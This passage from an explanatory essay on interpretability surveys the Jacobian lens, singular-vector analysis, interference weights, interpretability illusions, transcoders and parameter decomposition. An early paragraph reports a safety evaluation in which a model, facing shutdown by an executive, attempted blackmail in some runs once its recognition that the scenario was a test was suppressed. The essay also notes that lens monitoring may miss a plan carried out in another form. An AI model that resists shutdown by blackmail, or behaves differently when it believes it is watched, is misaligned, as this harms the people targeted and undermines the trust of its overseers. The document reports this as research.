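Gurnee and colleagues also gave the model passages that never named their own language. For a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish" whether the model was identifying the language, naming an author who wrote in it, or continuing the text. Swapping the word vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French" changed the first two answers, with Victor Hugo replacing Gabriel García Márquez, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The concept was equally visible in all three tasks even though only the first two depended on its word vector, so a readout alone can't establish what a later component uses.

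A wider intervention in the same study removed the ten most active word vectors at every position in a range of layers. It spared the words the model was most likely to output next, so that any drop in performance would not simply come from blocking the output. In the strongest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Sentiment classification, multiple-choice exam questions and extracting answers from a passage were almost unaffected. Performance on school maths problems fell less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, which suggests that written steps can replace some of the information in the removed vectors.

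They also tested whether word vectors influence behaviour in safety evaluations. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model read the prompt. When they removed the vectors for 28 such tokens, the share of responses that explicitly called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180 runs. The model still refused to blackmail the executive in most runs, so recognizing the test was not its only reason for refusing.

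### The middle layers

The lens gives useful readings only in part of the network, which Gurnee and colleagues place between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth. Earlier readouts are mostly noise, and later ones increasingly show the next token. For the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed the intermediate results in the order the calculation requires. 21 reached the top of the readout at about 71% of the depth, 42 at about 79%, and 49 near the end.

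The noise in early layers could mean that they contain no concepts the model can put into words, or that the averaged map fails across so many layers. An experiment that doesn't use the lens suggests that the lower boundary is at least partly real. The researchers replaced a country's input vector with a mixture of two countries' vectors and gradually changed the proportions. In early layers, the state moved smoothly from one country to the other, but from about layer 38 onward it switched abruptly. This shows that the model's processing changes at about that depth, but it doesn't rule out earlier concepts that the lens misses.

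### Do the weights favour these directions?

If many components use the word vectors, this should also be visible in the weights. Gurnee and colleagues passed individual directions through the next MLP layer and measured the length of the output. In the middle layers, the output for word vectors was up to about ten times as long as for random directions. The output for directions that individual neurons write to was about as long as for random ones.

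They also compared the word vectors with the weights of individual neurons. To exclude chance overlaps, they counted only cosines larger than 99.9% of those for random directions. By this measure, the word vectors connected more strongly than random directions did, both to neurons in the next layer that read from the stream and to neurons in the previous layer that write to it. The reading connections were strongest early in the middle range, and the writing connections peaked later.

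Some of the downstream result probably follows from the definition. The vector J_ℓᵀw depends on how later layers respond, so it tends to point in directions that those layers amplify. In the two-coordinate example, both word vectors lean towards the coordinate that J_ℓ doubles. Random directions and neuron outputs don't have this advantage. A fairer null model would keep J_ℓ but replace the unembedding vectors with random ones, to test whether words are special. The connections from earlier neurons are harder to explain this way, because the definition doesn't include their weights.

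The researchers searched the OV matrices for attention heads that amplify word vectors and keep them distinguishable from one another. Removing the top 1% of these heads left an average of 67% of the lens's top 25 tokens unchanged in the most affected layers, compared with 86% after removing random heads from the same layers. They also added a word vector to the user's message and asked the model whether it noticed an implanted thought. Removing the selected heads reduced the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while removing random heads did not reduce it. The selected heads therefore help carry the information between positions.

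### Concepts without names or relations

Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. It has vectors only for single tokens, so "blackmail" appears as the fragment "black". They built an extension that covers about 12,700 common words by averaging the model's states just before each word would appear. With this version, swapping "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German. But the extension sometimes showed the answer instead of the intermediate steps, as the tuned lens does.

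Even a readable list doesn't show how its words relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to a question about how many legs a spider has or to a story about eight spiders. Some readouts make no sense, and the researchers don't know whether these are noise or concepts without a single-token name. They also don't know what mechanism brings a concept into the J-space, or how to predict which tasks will depend on the J-space. Monitoring the lens could therefore miss a plan that the model carries out in some other form.

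### Singular directions of the lens in Gemma

One researcher decomposed the averaged maps of Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, to find the directions with the largest effects. Just before the unembedding, Gemma multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, and some factors are about 30 times smaller than others. When the researcher left these factors out, a few directions seemed to account for nearly all of the map's strength, but adding those directions to the residual stream had little effect on the model's text.

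When the factors were included, the layers formed early, middle and late groups like those in Anthropic's models. But the leading directions in early layers mostly spread tiny increases over tokens that almost never occur in ordinary text. The researcher concluded that the similarity among Gemma's early layers was spurious and suspected the same of Anthropic's models, but could not check them.

The researcher then ranked directions by how much they changed the probabilities of tokens the model was likely to produce. These directions are no longer strictly singular vectors, because the measure depends on the model's predictions. In layer 30, the top direction had British spellings at one end of its word list and business vocabulary at the other. The researcher gave the model the start of an article about an English village and pushed the stream along this direction. The model wrote about a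 manor and its lords when the stream was pushed one way, and about new homes and businesses when it was pushed the other way. The second direction separated casual, sometimes childlike language from academic and legal prose.

The strongest directions therefore seem to control the kind of document rather than a single concept. The analysis is unfinished and describes only two directions in detail, but it shows that reading the lens by words and decomposing it by strength can lead to very different interpretations.

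### A failed replication on GPT-2

Another test compared how highly the Jacobian lens and the logit lens ranked the model's own next token, using 60 prompts in GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. In the early layers of GPT-2 Small, its median rank for that token was in the thousands, while the logit lens's median rank was never worse than 43rd.

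The replication appears to have used the published formula. Its code was new, but replacing J_ℓ with the identity reproduced the logit lens exactly, and the gradients agreed with direct measurements. It averaged over 30 sequences instead of 1,000, though using 150 hardly changed the result. In Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues needed only 10 prompts for the lens to find intermediate concepts better than the alternatives.

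The two studies differ mainly in what they measured. The replication measured next-token prediction, the task on which the original researchers had already found the Jacobian lens to be the worst of the three. It didn't test whether the lens could find an unspoken intermediate, or whether exchanging word vectors would change an answer, so its main result doesn't contradict the central claims about the lens.

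A second measurement is more troubling, because the Jacobian lens is supposed to capture effects on later words. In layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, its loss on each of the next five tokens was about 8 to 9 nats higher than the logit lens's. Guessing uniformly from GPT-2's vocabulary would give a loss of only 10.8 nats per token, so the Jacobian lens probably often assigned high probability to the wrong words.

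Unusual positions or coordinates in GPT-2 may have distorted the average. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence improved the lens's typical rank in early layers from about 8,300 to 400, but it still lost at every layer. Keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in J_ℓ made it win at seven layers, but it did so by favoring common filler tokens such as commas, which can score well on a ranking test even when they have nothing to do with the prompt. Across the 60 prompts, it produced only nine different top tokens, all fillers of this kind.

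*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes a more favourable replication, in which Neel Nanda independently reproduced some of the findings on an open-weight model. In the same collection, Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory of consciousness that inspired the original paper, find many parallels with the J-space but urge caution in comparing the model with a human mind.

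The GPT-2 results may still reveal a limit on where the lens works. Gurnee and colleagues studied large production models and don't know how the J-space changes with size. Repeating the swaps on open models of different sizes that can all answer two-step questions would help separate the effect of size from that of using a different test.

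## Why is a spectrum not yet an explanation?

The word "spider" in a Jacobian lens readout became evidence about a computation only when Gurnee and colleagues replaced it with "ant" and the model's answer changed. Singular vectors and composition scores have also needed tests by intervention. Larger experiments wouldn't remove this need, because singular values leave out information that determines what a network computes, singular vectors have to be orthogonal, and a derivative describes only small changes. Interventions can also mislead, because they can succeed by a route that the network doesn't normally use.

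### One spectrum, many functions

Suppose two successive linear layers each double the first coordinate and halve the second. Together they multiply the first coordinate by 4 and the second by 1/4. Rotating the first layer's output by 90 degrees before it reaches the second layer leaves each layer's singular values at 2 and 0.5. But the second layer now halves the direction that the first one doubles, and doubles the one it halves, so together the two layers preserve every length. An analyst who had only the two lists of singular values couldn't distinguish this network from the original.

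If we rotate the output directions of a linear layer, rotating the next layer's input directions to match restores the original function. Many sets of weights can therefore compute the same function, and in a transformer the whole residual stream can be rotated this way. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) examined this in nine 70-million-parameter Pythia models that started from different random weights. A sparse autoencoder trained on one model reconstructed another model's activations worse than a constant average would. McCann then used one batch of activations to find the rotation that best maps one model onto the other. With this rotation, the autoencoder explained 85 to 99% of the variance, close to its score on the model it was trained on.

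McCann also claims that the rotations are statistically indistinguishable from uniformly random ones, which is harder to establish. The evidence is their distance from the identity matrix and the even spread of their eigenvalues around a circle, but a matrix that shifts every coordinate by one place would pass both tests without being random.

A singular vector from one model therefore has no meaning in another until someone aligns the two models. Within a single model the problem is milder, because a shared rotation leaves composition scores unchanged.

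Alignment doesn't remove every difference between models. McCann trained several two-layer transformers to track nested brackets, aligned them, and used the effects of disabling components in one model to predict the effects in the others. The correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69, far below the 0.99 threshold McCann had set in advance. Models that behave alike may still distribute the computation differently among their components.

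Even for a single network, several algorithms may fit the evidence. Researchers often test a candidate algorithm with interchange interventions, in which they copy part of the network's state from its run on one input into its run on another and count how often the output matches the algorithm's prediction. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) points out that earlier researchers proposed only a few candidates by hand, out of a vast space of possible algorithms. A high score for one candidate can't rule out untested algorithms.

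### Features that are not orthogonal

Suppose a layer writes three features along unit vectors that lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another:

(1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2).

If these vectors form the columns of a matrix F, then FFᵀ is 1.5 times the identity matrix. Both singular values are √1.5 ≈ 1.22, so any two perpendicular directions in the plane can serve as the left singular vectors. The decomposition identifies the plane but not the three features in it.

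Making the first feature 10% stronger breaks the tie, giving singular values of about 1.31 and 1.22. The first singular vector now points along the first feature. The second is (0, 1), the direction of the difference between the other two features, so an analyst might describe it as a learned contrast. If the second feature were 10% stronger instead, both singular vectors would turn by 60 degrees. Two layers with almost the same features can therefore have very different singular vectors.

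The Davis-Kahan theorem limits how far this can go. If a symmetric matrix changes by E, an eigenvector turns by an angle θ that satisfies

sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖ / δ,

where ‖E‖ is the largest singular value of E and δ is the gap between the original eigenvalue and its nearest neighbour. A similar theorem by Wedin covers singular vectors. When the gap is small compared with the change, the bound exceeds 1 and places no limit on the angle.

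In the earlier example of a 768 by 3072 random matrix, the average gap between neighbouring singular values is about 0.0014. Adding independent noise with that standard deviation to each weight, about 7% of the size of a typical weight, would thoroughly mix neighbouring singular vectors in the bulk, but would turn the singular vectors of an isolated outlier at 4.19 by only about one degree. An isolated outlier is stable enough to interpret by itself, but before interpreting a direction in the bulk, an analyst should check that small changes to the weights barely rotate it.

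If several singular values are nearly equal but well separated from the rest, the subspace they span is still stable. An analyst can report that subspace and use another method to look for features in it. Singular vectors sometimes match individual features, as *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* found in GPT-2 and Pythia. But a QK matrix of rank 64 has only 64 input directions with nonzero singular values, so if a head uses more than 64 features, some can't have a singular vector of their own.

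### Small changes and large ones

Explanations usually concern large changes, such as replacing one name with another, whereas a Jacobian predicts the effect of small ones. Suppose an attention head chooses between two positions with scores of 10 and 0. Softmax gives the first position a weight of 0.99995, and the derivative of this weight with respect to the first score is 0.000045. Based on the derivative, lowering the first score by 20 should reduce the weight by about 0.0009, but the weight actually falls from almost 1 to almost 0. The derivative shrinks as the head attends more decisively to one position, which makes the Jacobian less useful for explaining how the head chose that position.

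A ReLU layer is linear as long as the same neurons stay active, and its Jacobian changes whenever a neuron switches on or off. Each Jacobian therefore strictly applies to only one combination of active neurons, although combinations that differ in only one neuron may have similar Jacobians. In a bracket-tracking transformer, McCann examined 220,738 inputs to MLP layers with 256 neurons each and found 67,313 different combinations in the first layer and 145,834 in the second.

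McCann also tested whether gradients could predict the effect of replacing the output of each of Pythia's six blocks with its average. The correlation between the predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.05, though this figure is uncertain because the test had only six data points and eight short sequences. The predictions were also ten to a hundred times too small. In five of the bracket-tracking models, the correlations ranged from −0.63 to 0.59. McCann attributes the errors to the small gradients near a minimum of the loss. For example, if the loss is (x − 3)², the gradient at x = 3 is zero, but changing x to 0 raises the loss by 9.

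One remedy is to follow the gradient along the whole path. If a is the original activation and m is its replacement, integrated gradients uses the identity

L(a) − L(m) = ∫₀¹ ∇L(m + t(a − m)) · (a − m) dt.

With 32 points along the path, the correlation in Pythia rose to 0.98. McCann acknowledges that this is not evidence of understanding, because the two sides are equal by definition and any discrepancy comes from the numerical approximation. The calculation also takes more computation than replacing the activation and measuring the result. The individual gradients could still be informative, since a sudden change along the path would show where the network crosses a threshold. The Jacobian lens instead averages over different texts, which covers more situations but mixes the slopes on both sides of a threshold.

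### Connections that compression creates

Superposition affects weights as well as features. Suppose each of 4,096 tokens should raise the score of one particular output by 1 and leave the other outputs alone. If the signal has to pass through a 256-dimensional residual stream, the matrix of all these effects has a rank of at most 256. Its singular values must then satisfy

4096 ≤ Σₖ σₖ ≤ √256 × √(Σₖ σₖ²),

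because the intended effects add up to 4,096 and can't exceed the sum of the singular values. It follows that the squared entries of the matrix add up to at least 65,536. The intended effects account for only 4,096 of this, so the unintended ones have at least 15 times as much squared weight. When the interference is as small as possible, all 256 nonzero singular values equal 16. The spectrum then offers no way to separate the intended effects from the others.

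In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for unintended connections in a trained transformer. The model has one layer, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, a 256-dimensional residual stream and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder, a separately trained network that reproduces the layer's output from sparsely active features. They then multiplied the remaining matrices together to get about 331 million virtual weights connecting tokens, positions, features and outputs.

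To complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" raises the score of "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection can only make predictions worse, but it does little damage because other paths through the model usually outweigh it.

Turner and colleagues measured a weight's helpfulness by how much the loss rises when they remove it. They also estimated its effectiveness, which is how much it changes the predictions, for better or worse:

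effectiveness = ½ E[Var_p(a)].

Here a contains the weight's contributions to the token scores, and the variance is taken over tokens, weighted by their probabilities p. A weight that raises the score of a very unlikely token therefore has low effectiveness. The connection from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness instead of size put "T" first and "E" second, both plausible continuations.

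In another case, large weights were misleading about what a feature responds to. The feature was active on line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive weights came from token positions. Attention supplied an almost opposite signal about position, so the two nearly cancelled. The feature relied instead on attention to earlier code, while negative weights from other whitespace tokens kept it from responding to those tokens. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, however, the largest weights pointed to suitable characters and improved the predictions.

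Filtering out the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and filtering out 85% raised it by 0.07. Keeping only 1%, roughly as many weights as the original model has parameters, severely damaged performance. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights could provide 90% of the total benefit, but that would still leave about eight million weights to interpret in a one-layer model. They think describing the model in a better set of features is more promising than improving the filter.

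The communication map of GPT-2 has the same weakness, because a composition score includes directions that real inputs rarely use. Weighting connections by their effect on text addresses this, but it gives up the main advantage of a weights-only method, which is needing no data. Turner and colleagues needed about 537 million tokens to estimate effectiveness.

### Readable structure in random networks

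A feature can be easy to describe even if training had nothing to do with it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions whose weights they had replaced with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder and then used the descriptions to judge where the features were active.

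In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The trained version scored higher in small models, so the test could still partly distinguish them. Scores were close to chance in a control that gave a token a new random vector every time it appeared. This suggests that the random networks scored well because they preserved the identity of each token. A random matrix roughly preserves the angles between vectors, so a feature that responds to the word "Paris" can exist without training. Heap and colleagues also consider whether random layers add sparse structure of their own.

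The range of tokens that features responded to separated the models better. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected if they represented more abstract concepts, whereas in random models they still responded to one or a few. A good score therefore shows that a description fits a feature, but showing that the feature reflects learning requires a comparison with a random network.

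The word lists from GPT-2's singular vectors passed one comparison with random Gaussian matrices, which produced no coherent themes. A stronger test would keep the trained embeddings, randomize the layers between them, and apply the same automatic scoring to this model and the original.

### Interventions that activate a dormant path

An intervention can also produce the expected result for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network with three hidden units. An input x produces the hidden state (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third carries x to the output.

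Suppose a researcher runs the network on x = 1 but replaces the hidden state's component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the one from a run on x = 5. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Copying the signal would give the same output, but the third unit hasn't changed. Instead, the intervention used the first unit's difference between the two runs to activate the second unit.

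MLP layers provide many opportunities for this. GPT-2 Small's down-projection maps 3,072 neurons to 768 dimensions, so its null space has at least 2,304 dimensions, and changing the neurons along any of them has no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in the neurons of MLP layer 8 to reverse the position signal in the indirect-object task, and another in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows what happened when they copied each part from a prompt with the two names in the opposite order.

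| Part copied | Reduction in the correct name's lead | Predictions changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| All MLP neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Learned MLP direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Copying the entire MLP state slightly increased the correct name's lead, whereas copying only the learned direction nearly halved it. Removing the direction's null-space part, which can't influence the output by itself, eliminated most of that effect. This is strong evidence that the learned direction created a signal the layer doesn't normally send. A spectral method can identify the null-space part, because the right singular vectors with a singular value of zero span the null space.

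Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling such results illusions. They show that in the three-unit network, the null-space test can reject even the third unit, which carries the signal. That unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), has a null-space part of (0, −0.4, 0.8). Using only the remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5.

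Wu and colleagues leave the remaining part at its reduced length in their calculation, although copying the component along a direction normally requires a unit vector. They say that rescaling it would strengthen their objection, but in this example rescaling weakens the objection by moving the output all the way to 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 with rescaling, and 2.6 without it, so neither version of the test can distinguish the good direction from the misleading one here.

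Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in such a simple network, because rotating the hidden layer can exchange the roles of the two directions. In a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix MLP neurons with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model.

Wu and colleagues also regard the 4.2% success rate as a failure to find any relevant structure, since GPT-2 itself solves 91.6% of the problems. Makelov and colleagues reply in effect that a single component needn't change the answer by itself, because several contribute to the same signal. The low success rate weakens the claim that the learned direction would fool a careful researcher, but it doesn't explain why copying one direction has a much larger effect than copying the whole MLP state. A direction the network doesn't normally use might still be useful for controlling it, but an explanation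 of the normal computation shouldn't include that direction.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

The learned direction in the residual stream also had a larger effect than the whole vector. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show when this can happen. If Δ is the difference between the states in two runs and w is the gradient of the output score midway between them, copying the component along a unit vector d changes the score by approximately

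(w · d)(Δ · d) = dᵀMd, where M = ½(wΔᵀ + Δwᵀ).

M is the average of these matrices over many pairs of inputs. Its largest eigenvalue predicts the greatest effect that any single direction can have, and the sum of its eigenvalues predicts the effect of copying the whole state. Because some eigenvalues can be negative, a single direction can have more effect than copying the whole state.

For a single pair of inputs, the ratio of the greatest effect to the whole effect is

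(1 + cos θ) / (2 cos θ),

where θ is the angle between w and Δ. If cos θ is 0.2, the best direction has three times the effect of the whole state, and the rest of the state pushes the output back by two thirds of that amount. The best direction lies halfway between w and Δ. When w and Δ are perpendicular, the whole state has no effect, and the best direction is the equal mixture of dormant and disconnected directions that Makelov and colleagues describe. In their three-unit network, the best direction would raise the output by about 8.3, although copying the whole state raises it by only 4.

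Trained directions behave much as this analysis predicts. Tanyel and Ayvaz applied distributed alignment search, the usual method for finding such directions, to the last state before the output. For movie reviews in a small Qwen model, the standard objective gave a direction with 3.0 times the effect of changing the whole input. Across six small models, the factor ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. When they changed only the objective, to target the actual effect instead of a larger one, the results came close to that effect across fourteen models.

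Inside the networks, intervening on trained directions had a larger effect than copying the whole state at most of the places tested. Some trained directions had an effect even where copying the whole state had no significant effect, mostly by changing attention. A larger effect is therefore poor evidence that someone has located a concept more precisely.

The eigenvalues are a useful check before training because they give the effect to expect from the network and the maximum an optimizer could reach. The prediction leaves out higher-order effects, so it may be less accurate when saturated attention or thresholds matter. The inhibition directions that Merullo and colleagues took from GPT-2's weights are less likely to have inflated effects, since nobody trained them to maximize the change in output.

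### Cross-layer transcoders

Researchers can avoid the restriction to orthogonal directions by learning a set of features instead. A transcoder approximates an MLP layer as

MLP(x) ≈ Σₖ aₖ(x)dₖ,

where dₖ is the direction that feature k writes to and aₖ is its activation. The activation is zero unless the input passes a learned threshold. There can be more features than dimensions, and their directions can have any angle between them. A transcoder could therefore have one feature for each of the three directions at 120 degrees. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer and can write to the outputs of several later MLP layers, so the analyst doesn't have to follow a separate copy of it through each layer.

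The drawback is that the analyst now studies a replacement for the network. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes it hard to relate an explanation to the original weights, or to know whether the explanation will hold for different data. The replacement also covers only the MLP layers, so attention needs separate treatment.

The features also depend on training choices such as dictionary size. When Bushnaq and colleagues enlarged the dictionaries, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion, and they confirmed that the larger dictionaries were mainly splitting existing features into narrower ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists instability between training runs and identifiability among the problems of sparse autoencoders, which also learn a dictionary of features.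 A singular value decomposition is at least reproducible for a given matrix, apart from the signs of the singular vectors and the choice of vectors when singular values are equal.

Spectra could help compare dictionaries. If two training runs divide the same concept in different ways, their features may still span nearly the same subspace. The singular values of the matrix of overlaps between the two subspaces would show how closely the subspaces agree. The connections between features also pass through the low-dimensional stream, so a null model for interference is still needed.

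### Splitting the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition keeps the original network and divides its weight matrices into simpler parts. Bushnaq and colleagues, several of whom work at the company Goodfire, write each matrix as

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ.

They compare this to a singular value decomposition, except that the terms needn't be orthogonal and can outnumber the rank of the matrix, so the matrix alone no longer determines them. In the example with three features, any other set of three unit vectors spaced 120 degrees apart gives the same FFᵀ.

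Their method therefore uses the network's behaviour to choose between decompositions. A second network estimates each term's importance, g, at each token position on a scale from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies every term by a factor anywhere between its g and 1, and requires the model's predictions to stay nearly the same. It must therefore be possible to remove terms with g = 0 fully or partly, in any combination, with little effect on the predictions. During training, an optimizer searches for the most damaging combination of factors, which discourages solutions in which two terms seem unnecessary only because they cancel each other.

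When applied to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, the method left about 10,000 terms in use, and on average 205 of them mattered at any position. The original model had a loss of 2.71. Using only the terms with nonzero importance raised the loss to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. So the decomposition reproduces much of the model's behaviour but misses a good deal of what the model learned later.

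In one example, the model gave the word "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". An ordinary search for the important terms found six. They formed two readable paths, one carrying the gender of "princess" and the other detecting a verb that a pronoun might follow. Keeping only these terms raised the probability to 0.895. But when an optimizer adjusted the other terms within their permitted range, the probability fell below 0.0005. A more robust search kept 150 terms, and under the same kind of test the probability fell only to 0.443.

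Bushnaq and colleagues believe that many studies which search for small circuits have this problem. It may also affect Ahmad and colleagues' masks for GPT-2's singular directions, because matching the output with one setting of the masks doesn't show that the discarded directions are irrelevant. The new method isn't fully robust either. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial optimization and 25 after 160 steps. For comparison, setting every weight matrix to zero gives about 67. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable, but they don't yet have a clear standard for how much robustness is enough.

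The decomposition gave a lower loss than transcoders trained in the standard way, for the same number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when both methods had the same training objectives. The number of terms in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 when capacity increased eightfold, so the method seems to avoid dividing features indefinitely. Most terms in the attention matrices spanned several heads, which suggests that analysing one head at a time can split up a single computation.

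Some terms still mixed two unrelated functions, one for positive inputs along their reading direction and one for negative inputs, much like the two ends of a singular vector's word list. In an automatic test, the terms were about as coherent as transcoder features, but Heap and colleagues' results are a reason to repeat the test on a random network. The method also requires much more computation than a singular value decomposition, and although it worked on a small model, it may not work on a large one.

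### Eigenvectors of bilinear layers

A bilinear layer makes a nonlinear computation accessible to spectral methods by replacing the usual nonlinear function with a product. The layer multiplies its input by two matrices and then multiplies the results together, coordinate by coordinate. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the i-th rows of the two matrices, written as column vectors, the output along a chosen direction u is

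Σᵢ uᵢ(aᵢ · x)(bᵢ · x) = xᵀBx,

where B is the symmetric matrix ½ Σᵢ uᵢ(aᵢbᵢᵀ + bᵢaᵢᵀ). If B has eigenvalues λₖ and orthogonal unit eigenvectors qₖ, then

xᵀBx = Σₖ λₖ(qₖ · x)².

This formula holds for every input, whereas the Jacobian of an ordinary MLP layer describes the layer only near one input. The formula shows which input directions raise the chosen output, which lower it, and by how much.

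The eigenvectors still need interpretation. Suppose the output is x₁x₂, which is 1 when both features are present at strength 1 and 0 when either is absent. The eigenvalues are 1/2 and −1/2, with eigenvectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. These eigenvectors describe the sum and difference of the features, but the simplest explanation is that the layer multiplies one feature by the other. Eigenvectors are also orthogonal, so they can't all match the features when superposition makes the feature directions non-orthogonal.

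The analyst also has to choose the output direction u. In the last layer, the difference between two tokens' unembedding vectors is a natural choice if nothing nonlinear follows, but a middle layer has no obvious equivalent. A transcoder or a parameter decomposition could supply directions that later components use, and the eigenvectors would then show how the bilinear layer produces output along them.

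The main drawback is that designers must build the model with bilinear layers from the start. The gated MLP layers in Llama and Qwen are close to bilinear because they multiply two projections of the input, but one projection first passes through Swish. An analyst can remove Swish to get a bilinear approximation, but then has to check how much the model's behaviour changes.

### Knowing the size of what is left out

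All these methods discard some details, and an average error on sampled text doesn't show how much those details could matter on an unusual input. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose that interpretability methods should bound the influence of the details they discard. They mention truncating a spectrum as one way to choose those details.

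For a single matrix, the singular value decomposition already provides such a bound. If W_k contains only the k largest terms, then

‖Wx − W_kx‖ ≤ σₖ₊₁‖x‖

for every input x, and no other matrix of rank k has a smaller worst-case error. If the largest discarded singular value is 0.1 and the input has length 10, the output can be wrong by at most 1. A transcoder or a parameter decomposition could use the same calculation for the part of a matrix that it leaves unexplained.

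The bound is harder to extend through the rest of the network because later layers may amplify the error. If those layers are linear, the product of their largest singular values bounds the amplification, but the error grows that much only if every layer amplifies it as much as possible, so the bound can be far too high. A Jacobian would usually give a smaller estimate, but that estimate holds only for errors too small to change which neurons are active or where the heads attend.
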